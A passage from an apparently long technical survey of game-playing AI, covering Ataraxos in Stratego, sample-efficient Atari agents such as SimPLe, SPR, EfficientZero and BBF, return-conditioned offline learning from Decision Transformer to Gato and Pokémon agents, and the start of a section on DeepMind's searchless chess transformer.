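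| Search, 40 plies and 1,000 playouts | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| The same, with beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| The same, without the penalty for leaving the policy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

Ataraxos's full search took about 300 times as long as its network alone and added 123 rating points, which implies an expected score of 67% against the network. This gain isn't comparable to the 2,130 points AlphaGo Zero gained from search, because chance and bluffing compress ratings in Stratego. Ataraxos's search also imitates just one further step of training, which limits what it can add.

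Without the penalty, the search made Ataraxos 362 points weaker than its network alone. In the simulated games, the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search therefore exploits quirks of Ataraxos's own network that other opponents don't share. Explicit prediction with a wrong model of the opponent can thus be worse than no prediction.

With the full search, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that it wouldn't adapt to him and had time to prepare between games, so he had a chance to exploit it, which AlphaStar's ladder opponents did not. He didn't play the network alone in this version of the game. His 15% score corresponds to a rating deficit of about 300 points, so if search added 123 points, the network alone would still have been the favourite. This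 estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 games and a rating scale that Sokota and colleagues call flawed.

They did test the network alone in Barrage, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side. It played 50 games against each of three leading players, who also knew it wouldn't adapt.

| Opponent, world ranking | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Crot, 3rd | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
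| Axel Hangg, 4th | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Without search, the network scored 64% over 150 games. That result is very unlikely to be luck, although its narrow win over Niemeijer could easily be. With search, Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer rose from 55% to 67%, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent. Fifty games with search and fifty without are too few to measure that gain precisely, since chance alone could produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points.

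These results count against the essay's general claim. The Barrage network neither learned from tree search nor used it in play, yet it outscored three top players who each had 50 games to find a weakness. But strategy in Barrage is much narrower than in StarCraft, and a trained adversary like those that beat KataGo would be a harder test than human players.

No comparable StarCraft match has followed. *TStarBot-X* (2020) continued work on league training in the full game, and other researchers trained agents on recorded games alone. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes a return to hierarchical control, with one level for overall strategy and another for individual units.

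The most similar recent result comes from Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game that also hides much of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer policy by plain self-play, with wins and losses as the only reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the policy led the public one-against-one rankings in all ten weeks of a two-month trial. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, even though the first had 256 games in which to learn how it played.

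## How much play agents need to learn, with and without a model (2018–2026)

OpenAI Five needed thousands of years of simulated play, and Agent57 needed about 47 years for each Atari game. People learn to play most Atari games in minutes or hours. An agent's *sample efficiency* is how well it plays after a given amount of experience. Many researchers have expected transition models to improve it, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions can learn from situations it has never played through. An agent can use a learned model in three ways:

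- *Practice.* The agent plays inside the model and learns from the simulated results.
- *Features.* The agent learns to predict what comes next so that its network describes the screen in a more useful way. It doesn't use the predictions to choose actions.
- *Planning.* The agent tries out sequences of actions in the model before each move.

Only planning involves search during play.

### The Atari 100k test

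*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Atari 100k, now the usual test of sample efficiency. An agent may make 100,000 decisions in each game, which amounts to 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. This is about as long as the human testers were given to practise. DQN is usually trained on 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

The test covers 26 games, chosen by Kaiser and colleagues because their own agent or Rainbow did better than random play within the limit. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore missing, and a good score is weak evidence that an agent explores well. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a person already knows that balls roll and bullets destroy things, while most of these agents start from random weights.

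### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Researchers summarise the 26 human-normalised scores in different ways, and the choice of method can change which agent ranks first. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the runs from all the games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. The scores below are invented, with one run per game.

| Agent | Scores in eight games (%) | Mean | Median | IQM |
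|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20, 50, 850 | 125 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 37.5 | 60 | 45 |
| C | 20, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 60, 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A's high mean comes from a single game. B has the best median despite failing completely in three games. C has the best interquartile mean.

Reported scores also depend on luck. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five agents 100 times each on Atari 100k and checked how much the median score varied when they used only some of the runs. They found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, while the interquartile mean (IQM) needs far fewer. Most papers had reported three to five runs. Some had also reported an agent's best score during training instead of its final score, which made at least one weaker agent look like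 the stronger one.

### A learned video simulator

SimPLe, the agent that Kaiser and colleagues built, uses its model for practice. The model is a video-prediction network that takes four frames and an action and outputs the next frame and the reward. Training goes round a loop 15 times:

1. The model trains on the frames collected so far, which at first come from random play.
2. The policy practises inside the model, using PPO, the model-free method that also trained OpenAI Five.
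3. The improved policy plays the real game for 6,400 decisions and collects new frames.

Altogether the policy makes 15.2 million simulated decisions, about 150 for every real one.

The model's errors build up because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. SimPLe therefore restarts the simulation from a real stored frame every 50 decisions, and adds a value estimate at the end of each run to account for later rewards. In Pong, Freeway and Breakout, the model could predict every pixel correctly for up to 50 steps. The ball in Pong sometimes split in two, but this did little harm. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the tiny bullets tended to vanish, and the model failed to produce useful predictions.

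Freeway shows how simulated practice can help. The player moves a chicken across a busy road, and random play hardly ever gets it to the other side. Once a crossing happened, the model could learn from it and the policy could practise crossing as often as needed. SimPLe reached the maximum score in some runs, but in one failed run the chicken walked to the second lane and waited for a car to hit it.

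SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow and PPO in nearly all the games, though its advantage over PPO was gone by 500,000 decisions. It also needed a lot of computation. The model took about 32 milliseconds to simulate a frame, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for the Atari emulator. At those speeds, 15.2 million decisions take five and a half days in the model and less than two hours in the real game. Reducing the amount of real play needed is valuable for a robot but of little practical use on an emulator.

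### Replay as a substitute for a model

Rainbow's standard settings suit runs of 50 million decisions, so its poor start was unsurprising. For a fairer comparison, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) adjusted three settings in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*. Their data-efficient Rainbow updates its network after every decision instead of every fourth, begins learning from its replay memory sooner, and adds up 20 steps of actual reward instead of three before relying on an estimate. It learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions and beat SimPLe's original scores in 17 of the 26 games. After Kaiser and colleagues improved SimPLe, each method scored higher in 13 games.

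Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted that replay would do well. Like Lintunen and Machado, they treat learning from replay as a kind of planning, because it improves the agent with extra computation but no new data. Suppose the replay memory holds a transition in which action a led from state s to state s′ with reward r. Given s and a, a perfect model would return the same s′ and r, so the agent would learn the same thing. An imperfect model would return something less accurate and usually take longer. They argue that an agent that uses its model only to generate practice from states it has visited should do no better than it would with replay.

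The agent's current state will rarely be in its replay memory, so van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for planning ahead from that state. In a small grid world, their agent reached its goal in fewer steps when it searched deeper before moving. They also suggest running models backwards, from a state to the states that might have led to it. Model errors then distort the values of imaginary states, which matters less than distorting the values of real ones.

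Practice in a model can even make learning unstable. In a simple example, two states have no rewards, so both should be valued at zero, but a network with a single weight w values them at w and 2w. The model predicts that the first state leads to the second, and the agent updates only the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1.98w, which is always further from zero than w. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, w is multiplied by 1.098 each time and grows more than a hundredfold in 50 updates. Updating the second state would bring w back toward zero, but the agent never does this. Uniform replay of whole games avoids the problem because the memory also contains what happened after the second state.

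This kind of failure is not inevitable, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that SimPLe was stable enough to learn well. Their argument about replay applies only partly to SimPLe, because its simulated games run for 50 steps under the latest policy and so reach states that aren't in the replay memory. The 13–13 result suggests that SimPLe gained little from these new states, at least with the model it had.

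### Prediction as a training exercise

A learned model can help even if the agent never practises or plans with it. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, gave Rainbow an extra task during training. Their agent, SPR, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a small transition model predicts the lists for the next five screens from the current one and the actions taken. Training minimises

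L = L(Q) − 2 · Σ cos(ŷ(t+k), y(t+k)), summed over k = 1, …, 5.

Here L(Q) is Rainbow's usual loss, ŷ(t+k) is the list predicted for k steps ahead, and y(t+k) is the list the network computes from the actual screen. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

The network could make this task trivial by giving every screen the same description. To discourage this, the agent treats y as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced the cosine with an ordinary squared error, the mean score fell from 70% to 5%.

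They also tested how much the prediction task contributed:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with the same image changes, no extra task | 48% | 35% |
| Extra task without predicting later screens | 51% | 27% |
| Prediction one step ahead | 57% | 30% |
| Prediction up to five steps ahead (SPR) | 70% | 42% |

The image changes are small random shifts and colour variations that make the training screens more varied. Predicting several steps ahead accounts for most of SPR's gain. During play, SPR does not use its transition model and takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the model helps only by shaping the features the network learned.

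### EfficientZero and BBF

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that uses search, was the first agent to pass the human baseline on Atari 100k by both mean and median. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. DQN had reached 220% and 96% with 500 times the data.

MuZero learns poorly from two hours of play because rewards, values and policies alone provide too little training signal for its model. EfficientZero adds a task much like SPR's, which trains the model's predicted state to match the network's representation of the next screen. It also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for instance, the exact frame in which a player will lose the point is hard to predict, but a player who doesn't move will clearly miss the ball. Finally, EfficientZero uses its model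 to correct value targets from old experience, because a weaker policy chose those actions.

Ye and colleagues call the feature-prediction task critical in most games with visual input and limited data. EfficientZero also uses MCTS in both training and play, so its overall score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from planning during play.

Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a search-free agent built on a successor of SPR. Its IQM was above 100%, similar to EfficientZero's. It ran for about six hours per game on one GPU, at most a quarter of EfficientZero's running time.

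BBF's network has 15 convolutional layers, compared with three in DQN, and each layer is four times as wide as in the standard version of the design. BBF updates the network eight times per decision, or 800,000 times in all. This much repetition would normally make a network fit its earliest experience too closely. Every 40,000 updates, BBF therefore resets the final layers to random values, moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values, and trains the network again from the replay memory. This makes about 20 rounds of training on the same two hours of play.

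After each reset, BBF starts by adding up ten steps of actual reward before using an estimate of later rewards, and gradually reduces the ten steps to three. Using more steps speeds up learning, while using fewer eventually gives more accurate values. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period, so distant rewards count for more once the agent has learned the basics.

BBF's success supports van Hasselt and colleagues' view that an agent can learn a lot from replay. BBF isn't entirely model-free, because it keeps SPR's prediction task during training. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, ranks that task only sixth among BBF's ingredients, behind the larger network, the frequent updates, the resets, the changing stretches over which it counts rewards, and a penalty on large weights.

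### Practice in imagination

The Dreamer agents returned to SimPLe's idea of practising inside a model, but their models predict compact internal states instead of whole frames. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which doesn't search when it plays the real game. When the researchers blocked different training signals from shaping the agent's internal features, they found that it depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on predicting rewards and values. The model is therefore a source of useful features as well as a place to practise.

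DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Finding a diamond takes a long series of tasks, including making an iron pickaxe, in a world that is different each time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Each copy of DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, and all of them found diamonds at some point during training.

Planning may still have an edge when data is limited. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended EfficientZero to tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, and reported a large lead over DreamerV3 with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions. But the two agents differ in much more than their use of search, so the lead may not come from planning.

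A compact description can leave out small details that matter to the player, like the bullets that SimPLe's model lost. DIAMOND, from *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), generates simulated frames with diffusion, a technique widely used in image generators. It reached a mean of 146% on Atari 100k, the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a learned model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

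*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced MR.Q, which goes further in using models to learn features. It trains on tasks taken from model-based learning, meant to produce features from which the network can calculate values almost linearly. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MR.Q never plans or generates simulated play, and that it is smaller and faster than comparable model-based agents.

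A table in *NASDAQ* (2026) allows a rough comparison of MR.Q with DreamerV3. DreamerV3 scored higher in six of the first nine games alphabetically, including Battle Zone, by 20,300 to 6,350, and Bank Heist, by 398 to 23. MR.Q scored higher in the other three, Amidar, Asterix and Breakout. It also did better in Freeway, which is outside those nine, scoring 19 to DreamerV3's 0. Simulated practice may explain DreamerV3's lead in some games, but the two agents also have different networks and learning methods.

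Recent work has improved BBF without using a model in a new way. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates, which reduces random errors. With two updates per decision, the five networks together reached an IQM of 96%, compared with 84% for a single network, but they scored higher than the single network in only 15 of the 26 games. Making one network about five times as large instead lowered the IQM to 72%.

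Other recent work shares one model between games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110% for a single model, compared with 114% for STORM, an earlier model-based agent.

The table compares agents by score, playing time and computation. DQN is included for reference.

| Agent | Use of a learned model | Play per game | Score | Computation per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
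| DQN | None | 39 days | Mean 220%, median 96% | 12.5 million updates |
| SimPLe | Practice | 2 hours | Mean 44%, median 14% | 15.2 million simulated decisions |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | None | 2 hours | Mean 29%, median 16% | 100,000 updates |
| SPR | Features | 2 hours | Mean 70%, median 42% | 200,000 updates |
| EfficientZero | Features, planning | 2 hours | Mean 194%, median 109% | At least 4 times BBF's running time |
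| BBF | Features | 2 hours | IQM above 100% | 800,000 updates, about 6 GPU-hours |
| DIAMOND | Practice | 2 hours | Mean 146% | – |
| Five BBF networks | Features | 2 hours | IQM 96% | 8 times that of one network with the same settings |

Each update takes more computation in a larger network, so the number of updates is only a rough guide to total computation. Clark and colleagues found that sample-efficient agents generally make poor use of computing time, which their designers weren't trying to save.

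### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Models have a clearer advantage when an agent can't play the real game during training. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned Minecraft from recorded play and practised only inside its model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, and it outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, by a clear margin with a hundredth of the data. Unlike replay, which contains only what the recorded players did, a model can also simulate the results of the agent's own choices.

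The model helped in two separate ways. Agents that imitated the recorded players did better with the model's features than with those of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, or with a network trained from scratch. Practice inside the model then improved the policy beyond what imitation had achieved. The comparison doesn't include planning or show whether Q-learning from the same recordings could have done as well. Learning from less data required a two-billion-parameter model and 256 to 1,024 specialised processors.

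The Atari results show that an agent can reach human-level scores after two hours of play without search or simulated practice, although predicting future features during training helps. They measure how much play an agent needs to become skilled, and don't settle whether a skilled agent needs to predict anything when it acts. SimPLe and DreamerV3 simulate the consequences of millions of moves during training, but neither does so when choosing moves in the real game.

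## Agents trained on recorded games, from Decision Transformer to Gato and after (2021–2026)

Dreamer 4 learned a simulator from recorded play and practised inside it. A more direct approach is to train a network to predict the next action in the recordings, then have it play the actions it predicts. AlphaStar started with plain imitation of this kind, which copies weak players along with strong ones. In 2021, researchers found a simple way to control how good a player the network copies. Their work belongs to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without playing the game.

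### Asking for a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recorded game as a sequence:

R̂(1), s(1), a(1), R̂(2), s(2), a(2), …

Here s(t) is the state, a(t) is the action and R̂(t) is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from step t to the end of the recording. If a game brought rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2. A transformer of the type used in language models reads the last 30 steps (50 in Pong), and training minimises the average of

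−log P(a(t) | R̂(t), s(t), earlier steps).

The loss counts only errors in the actions. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting states or returns did not improve performance.

The return-to-go is unknown during play, so the user supplies a target. If the user enters 3, the network picks an action that tended to be followed by 3 more points in the recordings. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, so the input becomes 2 after the agent scores 1 point. The network chooses each action in one forward pass, without search.

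Chen and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, using 500,000 transitions per game, or 1% of a DQN agent's experience. The table compares Decision Transformer's human-normalised scores with those of the same network trained without returns and those of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives cautiously low values to actions missing from the recordings.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | CQL |
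|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 268% | 139% | 211% |
| Pong | 106% | 85% | 112% |
| Q*bert | 15% | 17% | 104% |
| Seaquest | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Most of these differences are uncertain, because each game had only three runs and the standard deviation in Breakout was 98 points. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, imitating only the best recordings often worked as well as Decision Transformer. In one walking task, imitating the best 25% scored 81, compared with 74 for Decision Transformer. Asking the model for a high score may therefore do little more than select the better games to copy.

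### The same kind of network as a planner

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a similar network trained to predict states and rewards as well as actions. It can therefore continue a game by itself, which makes it a learned transition model. In one simulated walking task, its 100-step continuations looked the same as real movement, whereas those of a conventional one-step model drifted into physically impossible poses.

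The program chooses actions by beam search:

1. From the current state, the network generates several candidate steps, each with an action, a reward, a next state and an estimate of later reward.
2. The program keeps the few lines with the highest reward so far plus estimated later reward.
3. It extends these lines in the same way for a set number of steps.
4. It takes the first action of the best line, observes what really happens and starts again.

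The Trajectory Transformer thus searches, even though its network is much like Decision Transformer's. The two differ in what the network learned to predict and how the program uses its output.

### Why asking for a high return can reward luck

Suppose a game consists of one choice. Action A scores +10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, so it averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Action B always scores +5. The recordings contain 1,000 games, half with each action. About 50 games end with +10, all after action A. When conditioned on a return of 10, Decision Transformer picks A and loses 8 points per game on average. More recordings would not help, because A would still be the only action that leads to +10.

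Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that such training approaches with unlimited data:

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

Here g is the requested return and β(a|s) is how often the recorded players chose a in state s. P(g|s,a) is how often g followed that choice, and P(g|s) is how often g followed s overall. For A and a return of 10, this comes to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

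In this game a user could get B by asking for 5, but only if they knew that 5 was the best available average. In other games no request works, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one whose only results are 0 and 1. If a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded players chose the good one in only 100 of 1,000 games, each action produced 90 wins. A network asked for a win then chooses the good action half the time, and a network asked for a loss almost never chooses it. Q-learning avoids the problem because it compares the actions' average results, 0.9 and 0.1.

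They also prove a limit on how far the agent's average return can fall short of the request. For a game of H decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result and α is the share of recordings that achieved the requested return. Without chance, ε is 0 and the agent gets what the user asked for. But if ε is 0.001, α is 0.1 and H is 100, the limit is 120 points in a game worth at most 100, so it guarantees nothing.

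The standard tests hid this weakness because, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*, Atari games and the usual robot simulators are deterministic or nearly so. Board games without dice still have an unpredictable opponent. If the recorded players were careless, a trap that works only against a careless reply will look like an excellent move.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, changes the returns that the network learns from. A second network sorts the recordings into groups, and a third tries to predict the next state using the group label. The sorting network is trained to produce labels that identify the player's actions but don't help to predict chance events. ESPER then replaces each game's return with the average for its group. In the example, all games with A would get a return of −8 and all games with B would get 5, so the network would choose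 B when asked for 5, and no game would be labelled with a return of 10.

The table shows each method's best average result in three games involving chance, on a scale where 1 is the highest achievable average. In Connect Four, the randomness came from the opponent.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
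| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER does need a network that predicts next states, but only during training. CQL solved the gambling game without one.

### Joining parts of different recordings

Return-conditioned agents also have trouble combining the good parts of separate games, even where nothing is left to chance. This is the *stitching* problem. Take a small maze with two starting points, S and T, a junction J, a dead end D and a goal G:

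```
      T
      |
 S -- J -- D
      |
      G
```

In the recordings, every player who started at S turned into the dead end and scored 0, while every player who started at T went through the junction J to the goal G and scored 1. An agent starting at S should go to J and turn towards G, but no recording contains that whole route.

The combination of state S and a requested score of 1 point never appeared in the Decision Transformer's training data. Even if the model reaches J, its input still includes the start at S, and every recorded player with that start went on to D. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns from single steps, so it can combine the two sets of recordings at J, which appears in both. The step from J to G gives J a value of 1, so the step from S to J gets a target of 0.99 × 1.

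Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a version of this test in which a point moves around a plane with a wall. Decision Transformer failed completely. A simpler return-conditioned network that received only the current state did almost as well as the Q-learning methods. It succeeded mainly by following the recorded players to the place where their routes met. When the researchers added recordings that initially led away from that place, this network failed too.

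The number of recordings needed can be as much of an obstacle. In another example from the same paper, this one without chance, a return-conditioned agent needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings to learn the better first move in a game of H decisions, or about ten billion for a game of 20 decisions. A Q-learning agent needs recordings of the individual steps but not of a complete good game.

Chen and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result after training Decision Transformer on random walks through a small graph. The network found the shortest routes when it generated the highest plausible return at every node. But random walks on a small graph sometimes take the shortest route by chance, so this result doesn't show that the network can join parts of different recordings.

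*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still calls stitching "the central limitation" of this approach and covers two variants that address it, QDT and Elastic DT. QDT replaces the recorded returns with values from Q-learning, which would label the junction with a 1 whatever the player did next. Elastic DT shortens the network's memory when earlier play has gone badly, so the agent could ignore that it started at S.

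Despite these weaknesses, Decision Transformer can still beat Q-learning. Trained on only 25 human recordings of a simulated hand handling a pen, it beat the Q-learning methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested, one of which was highly unstable. *RvS* (2021) treats requesting a return as one option in a wider family of methods, which can also request a goal state.

### One network for many games

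Atari suits return-conditioned agents because the games involve little chance and recordings are plentiful. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters on 41 games at once. The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of training and covered 4.1 billion steps.

The right request differs from game to game, so the network also predicts the return, and the program samples a target at each step in proportion to

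P(R) · exp(10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)).

The possible returns run from −20 to 100. Suppose the network gives a 95% chance to a return of 20, about 5% to 60 and 0.01% to 100. After weighting, the program picks 20 with probability 39%, 60 with 58% and 100 with 3%. The weighting favours high returns, but the program seldom picks one whose predicted probability is close to zero. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) later improved scores across many Atari games by calculating target returns for each game from the recordings, without further training.

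The network's interquartile mean score was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recordings, and it beat plain imitation in 31 of 41 games. Networks trained on a single game still did better. Larger versions scored higher, whereas CQL didn't benefit from more parameters. All these figures come from one training run per model.

Lee and colleagues then trained the network briefly on 1% of the recordings from each of five new games. It outperformed the other pretrained methods in all five. Every pretrained method, including CQL, beat a CQL agent trained from scratch, so pretraining on other games helped. But they didn't test whether the network could play a new game without first training on it.

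*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) went well beyond Atari with Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter network that learned 604 tasks, including video games, robot control, image captioning and conversation. Its control data was 63 million episodes, mostly from specialised reinforcement-learning agents. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that achieved at least 80% of the specialist's score, so Gato doesn't need to be given a target return. Instead, it receives part of a successful demonstration, which shows what task to perform.

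Gato reached at least half the specialist's score in more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0%. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51 games, so sharing one network among hundreds of tasks weakened Gato's Atari play. In the other seven games, the specialists that had produced the recordings were below human level themselves, and imitation didn't lift either network above it.

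To test transfer, Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Broad pretraining helped most in balancing a pole and assembling an object. In a fruit-collecting game, pretraining on similar 3D games was enough. In Atari Boxing, a network with random weights did better than any pretrained one, even one pretrained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. This one game is too little evidence that pretraining doesn't transfer within Atari, since Lee and colleagues had found a benefit in all five of their new games.

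*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. Gato's best transfer result came from stacking blocks with a real robot arm. All its earlier stacking data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

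### Pokémon battles from ten years of records

Competitive Pokémon is a much harder test of learning from recordings because it involves both chance and hidden information. Each player brings a team that the opponent can't see at first. On every turn, both players secretly choose a move for their active Pokémon or swap it for another. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, collected 475,000 battles saved on the website Pokémon Showdown since 2014. The logs record what a spectator saw, so the researchers reconstructed each player's view and filled in hidden details with typical team choices.

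Their transformers, with up to 200 million parameters, read the battle so far and choose one of nine actions. They use neither search nor a transition model. Instead of requesting a return, the best agent trains on a selection of recorded actions. A second output learns Q-values, and the policy imitates an action only if its advantage is positive:

A(h,a) = Q(h,a) − average of Q(h,a′) over the policy's own choices a′,

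where h is the history of the battle. This also solves the gambling example. A policy that chooses A and B equally often averages −1.5 points, so A has an advantage of −6.5 and B has +6.5. Training then ignores every game with A, including the lucky ones.

| Training data | Estimated chance of beating a random ranked player |
|---|---|
| Human battles | 41–58% |
| Human battles and recorded self-play | 64–80% |

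The ranges cover four versions of the game. For comparison, the very best human players are at 74–90%. The best agent ranked in the top 10% of active players and peaked at 31st in the world in one version. It also beat Foul Play, a strong engine that searches with a simulator, in the two versions with the longest battles and drew with it in the other two. This is one of the clearest cases of a search-free player matching one that searches, although Foul Play is a hand-built engine and not the same network with search added.

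The best agent learned from about five million recorded games, each seen from one player's side. Most were battles between earlier agents, which Grigsby and colleagues deliberately gave unusual teams. When they used realistic teams and let an agent play recent versions of itself, it became much better against its earlier version but improved inconsistently against people, whom it played as if they were copies of itself.

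In long battles, especially against rare teams, the agents sometimes started making nonsensical choices. Imitators often have this problem, because one mistake can lead to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which adapts a multimodal language model to games, robots and computer interfaces, likewise reports that training on demonstrations alone rarely produces an agent that copes with mistakes.

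More recent generalist agents also build on such language models. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for virtual worlds that runs on Google's Gemini and can reason in words about a goal. Such reasoning can include predicting what an action will do, so SIMA 2's successes aren't evidence for search-free play in the way the Pokémon results are.

### Predicting an action and predicting the world

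Decision Transformer, its multi-game version and Gato all take in screens, but none is trained to predict the next one. Chen and colleagues found that predicting states brought no improvement, which suggests that such training wasn't needed in practice, at least in tasks with little randomness.

A return-conditioned network does have to learn something about consequences, but only how actions affect the score. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula, it must weight how often the recorded players chose each action by P(g|s,a), the probability that the action leads to the requested return. If A's losses came from a rockfall in one version of the gambling game and from a thief in another, with the same odds, the trained network would make the same choices in both.

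Gato's training doesn't require even that, because it only copies actions. The players Gato copies, like those AlphaGo's first policy network copied, may have looked ahead, but the training target doesn't determine whether Gato itself computes any of the consequences. Copies are also imperfect, as Ju and colleagues found when they tested Go networks on ladders.

Copying helps least when an agent reaches a situation that the recorded players handled badly or never met. The agent then needs some estimate of where its own actions lead, but that estimate doesn't have to describe future states. In the maze, the value Q-learning gives the junction is enough.

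## DeepMind's chess transformer and the dispute over its grandmaster rating (2024)

Decision Transformer and Gato learned from recorded moves. In chess, a strong engine can also judge moves the players didn't make. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from human games, ignored the moves that followed and trained a transformer to reproduce the judgements of the engine Stockfish 16. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz games, which allow each player only a few minutes. Chess players and the developers of Leela Chess Zero soon questioned what that rating meant.

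### Fifteen billion labelled moves

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, most of them between people of widely varying strength. The games contained about 530 million distinct positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion move values, or about 29 per position. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or more than 24 years, to do this. The resulting dataset, called ChessBench, therefore contains the results of extensive search completed before the network played any games.

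Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score c into winning chances:

W = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c)).

A one-pawn advantage gives a win percentage of 59%, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75%. The network learns to predict which of 128 bands, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, contains the win percentage. For a position s, a move a and the correct band z, training minimises −log P(z|s,a).

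This loss treats a guess in the neighbouring band as no better than one at the far end of the scale. The later version of the paper replaced it with a method that Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues had tested on the same task in *Stop Regressing* (2024). This method spreads each target over several bands in a bell curve. With their usual setting, a target in the middle of a band puts about 50% of the probability on that band, 23% on each neighbour and 2% on each of the next two. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the largest network trained this way nearly matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move.

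### Values or imitation

Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a move, each with its own network:

- *Action values.* The program picks the move a with the highest Σ z · P(z|s,a), summed over the bands. This is the method behind the published ratings.
- *State values.* This is a one-ply value lookup, which picks the move with the lowest Σ z · P(z|T(s,a)), the opponent's expected result after the move.
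- *Imitation.* The network learns only which move Stockfish rated best, and the program picks the move with the highest P(a|s).

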